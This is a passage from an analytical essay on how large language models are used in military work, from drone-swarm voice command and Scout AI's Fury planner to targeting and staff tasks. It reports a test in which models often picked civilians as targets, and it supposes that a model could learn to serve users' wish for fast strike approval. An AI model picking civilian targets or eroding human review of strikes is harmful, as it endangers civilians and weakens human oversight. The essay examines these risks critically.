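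Translating an order in this way needs little learning from interaction. If someone says "send two vehicles round the north side and wait at the red post", the LLM outputs two vehicle numbers, a route and a stopping point, and existing software on each vehicle does the driving. The main risk is that the LLM misinterprets which side is meant. The system can reduce this risk by showing the operator its interpretation before the vehicles move, and a saved note can record what this operator usually means.

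OpenAI's part in the contest was limited to this translation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). People familiar with the project said that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets.

Some companies give the model a larger role. Scout AI filmed a demonstration in California in which its Fury system turned a commander's objective into a plan for a ground vehicle and several drones, then submitted the plan for approval. Fury then gave each vehicle its task in ordinary language, adjusted the plan as the situation changed and assessed the result. New Atlas contrasts this with older drones, which follow scripted plans with a fixed set of alternatives. Adjusting a plan in response to events is learning from interaction, within one mission. But a company's film of a successful run does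 not show how often the system fails.

The contest may provide better evidence. The Pentagon said on 19 November that it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### Steering and aiming

The argument against LLMs is strongest for moment-to-moment control, because general LLMs are often too slow even for robot arms. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels about 67 centimetres between frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second.

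Many drones instead use small vision networks that run fast enough on an onboard computer to keep up with the camera. They take in pixels and output an object's position or a steering command. They do not process text and cannot discuss a plan. Engineers retrain them when the enemy adapts, as in Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is evidence about machines in war but not about LLMs.

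The boundary may not last. According to OODA Loop, Scout AI plans to use Fury, a family of vision-language-action models built on existing LLMs, for logistics first and autonomous weapons later. Such models react much faster than general LLMs but share the limits of other robot models.

### How much the limit matters

One view is that the limit hardly matters, because most headquarters work is reading, writing and discussion. On this view, a model that summarises well is useful even if it retains nothing from one day to the next. Officers change posts every few years, so staffs already store much of what they learn in files that an LLM can read. AI can also save a lot of time. Defense.info reports that in one series of US Air Force exercises, it cut the time needed to evaluate a wargame from several hours to a few minutes.

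The opposing view is that counting tasks is misleading, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose an army uses a model for 9,900 summaries and 100 decisions about whom to strike, and one output in 100 is badly wrong. About 99 summaries will need correcting and one strike will hit the wrong people. Summaries make up 99% of the tasks, but nearly all the harm comes from that one strike.

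Critics add that speed makes it harder for people to catch errors. Fortune (2026) reports that Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers, told the Guardian that AI recommends targets faster in some ways than "the speed of thought". Klare quotes a researcher at the think tank Chatham House who fears that human approval could become a formality. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) argues that AI has not reduced the need for human judgement. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that AI has been central to American warfighting since the Iran campaign, and they warn against discarding older arrangements. In a November 2026 test, current models often picked civilians when choosing targets in drone and satellite images, according to Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*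 (2026).

The critics are right about where the harm falls, but a model that learned in use would not necessarily prevent it. It might learn that its users want fast approval. A person with enough time and current information can stop a wrong strike even if the model never learns. Fixed weights are a more direct handicap in tasks that require fast control against an enemy that adapts, but armies mostly use networks other than language models for those tasks.

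| Task | Does it need learning from interaction? | Who or what learns | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports and intelligence | Little, but the data must be current | Analysts and the people who maintain the databases | Very wide use and great speed; outdated data probably contributed to the Minab strike |
| Staff planning | Yes, but results come late and are hard to interpret | Commanders and staffs | Four models passed an oral exam in early 2026; an older one misled a wargame team; no public tests of newer models |
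| Logistics | Some, with clear feedback | The organisation, through its records and planning software | Donovan guessed movement times in 2025; little else is public |
| Cyber operations | Yes, with feedback in seconds | The model within a session, and its notes afterwards | Strong results in civilian software work; little public military evidence |
| Giving uncrewed vehicles orders in words | Little | Operators, who correct misread orders | A company demonstration; contest results not yet public |
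| Moment-to-moment control | Yes, where conditions change | Engineers, who retrain small networks | Small networks do this work; general LLMs are too slow |
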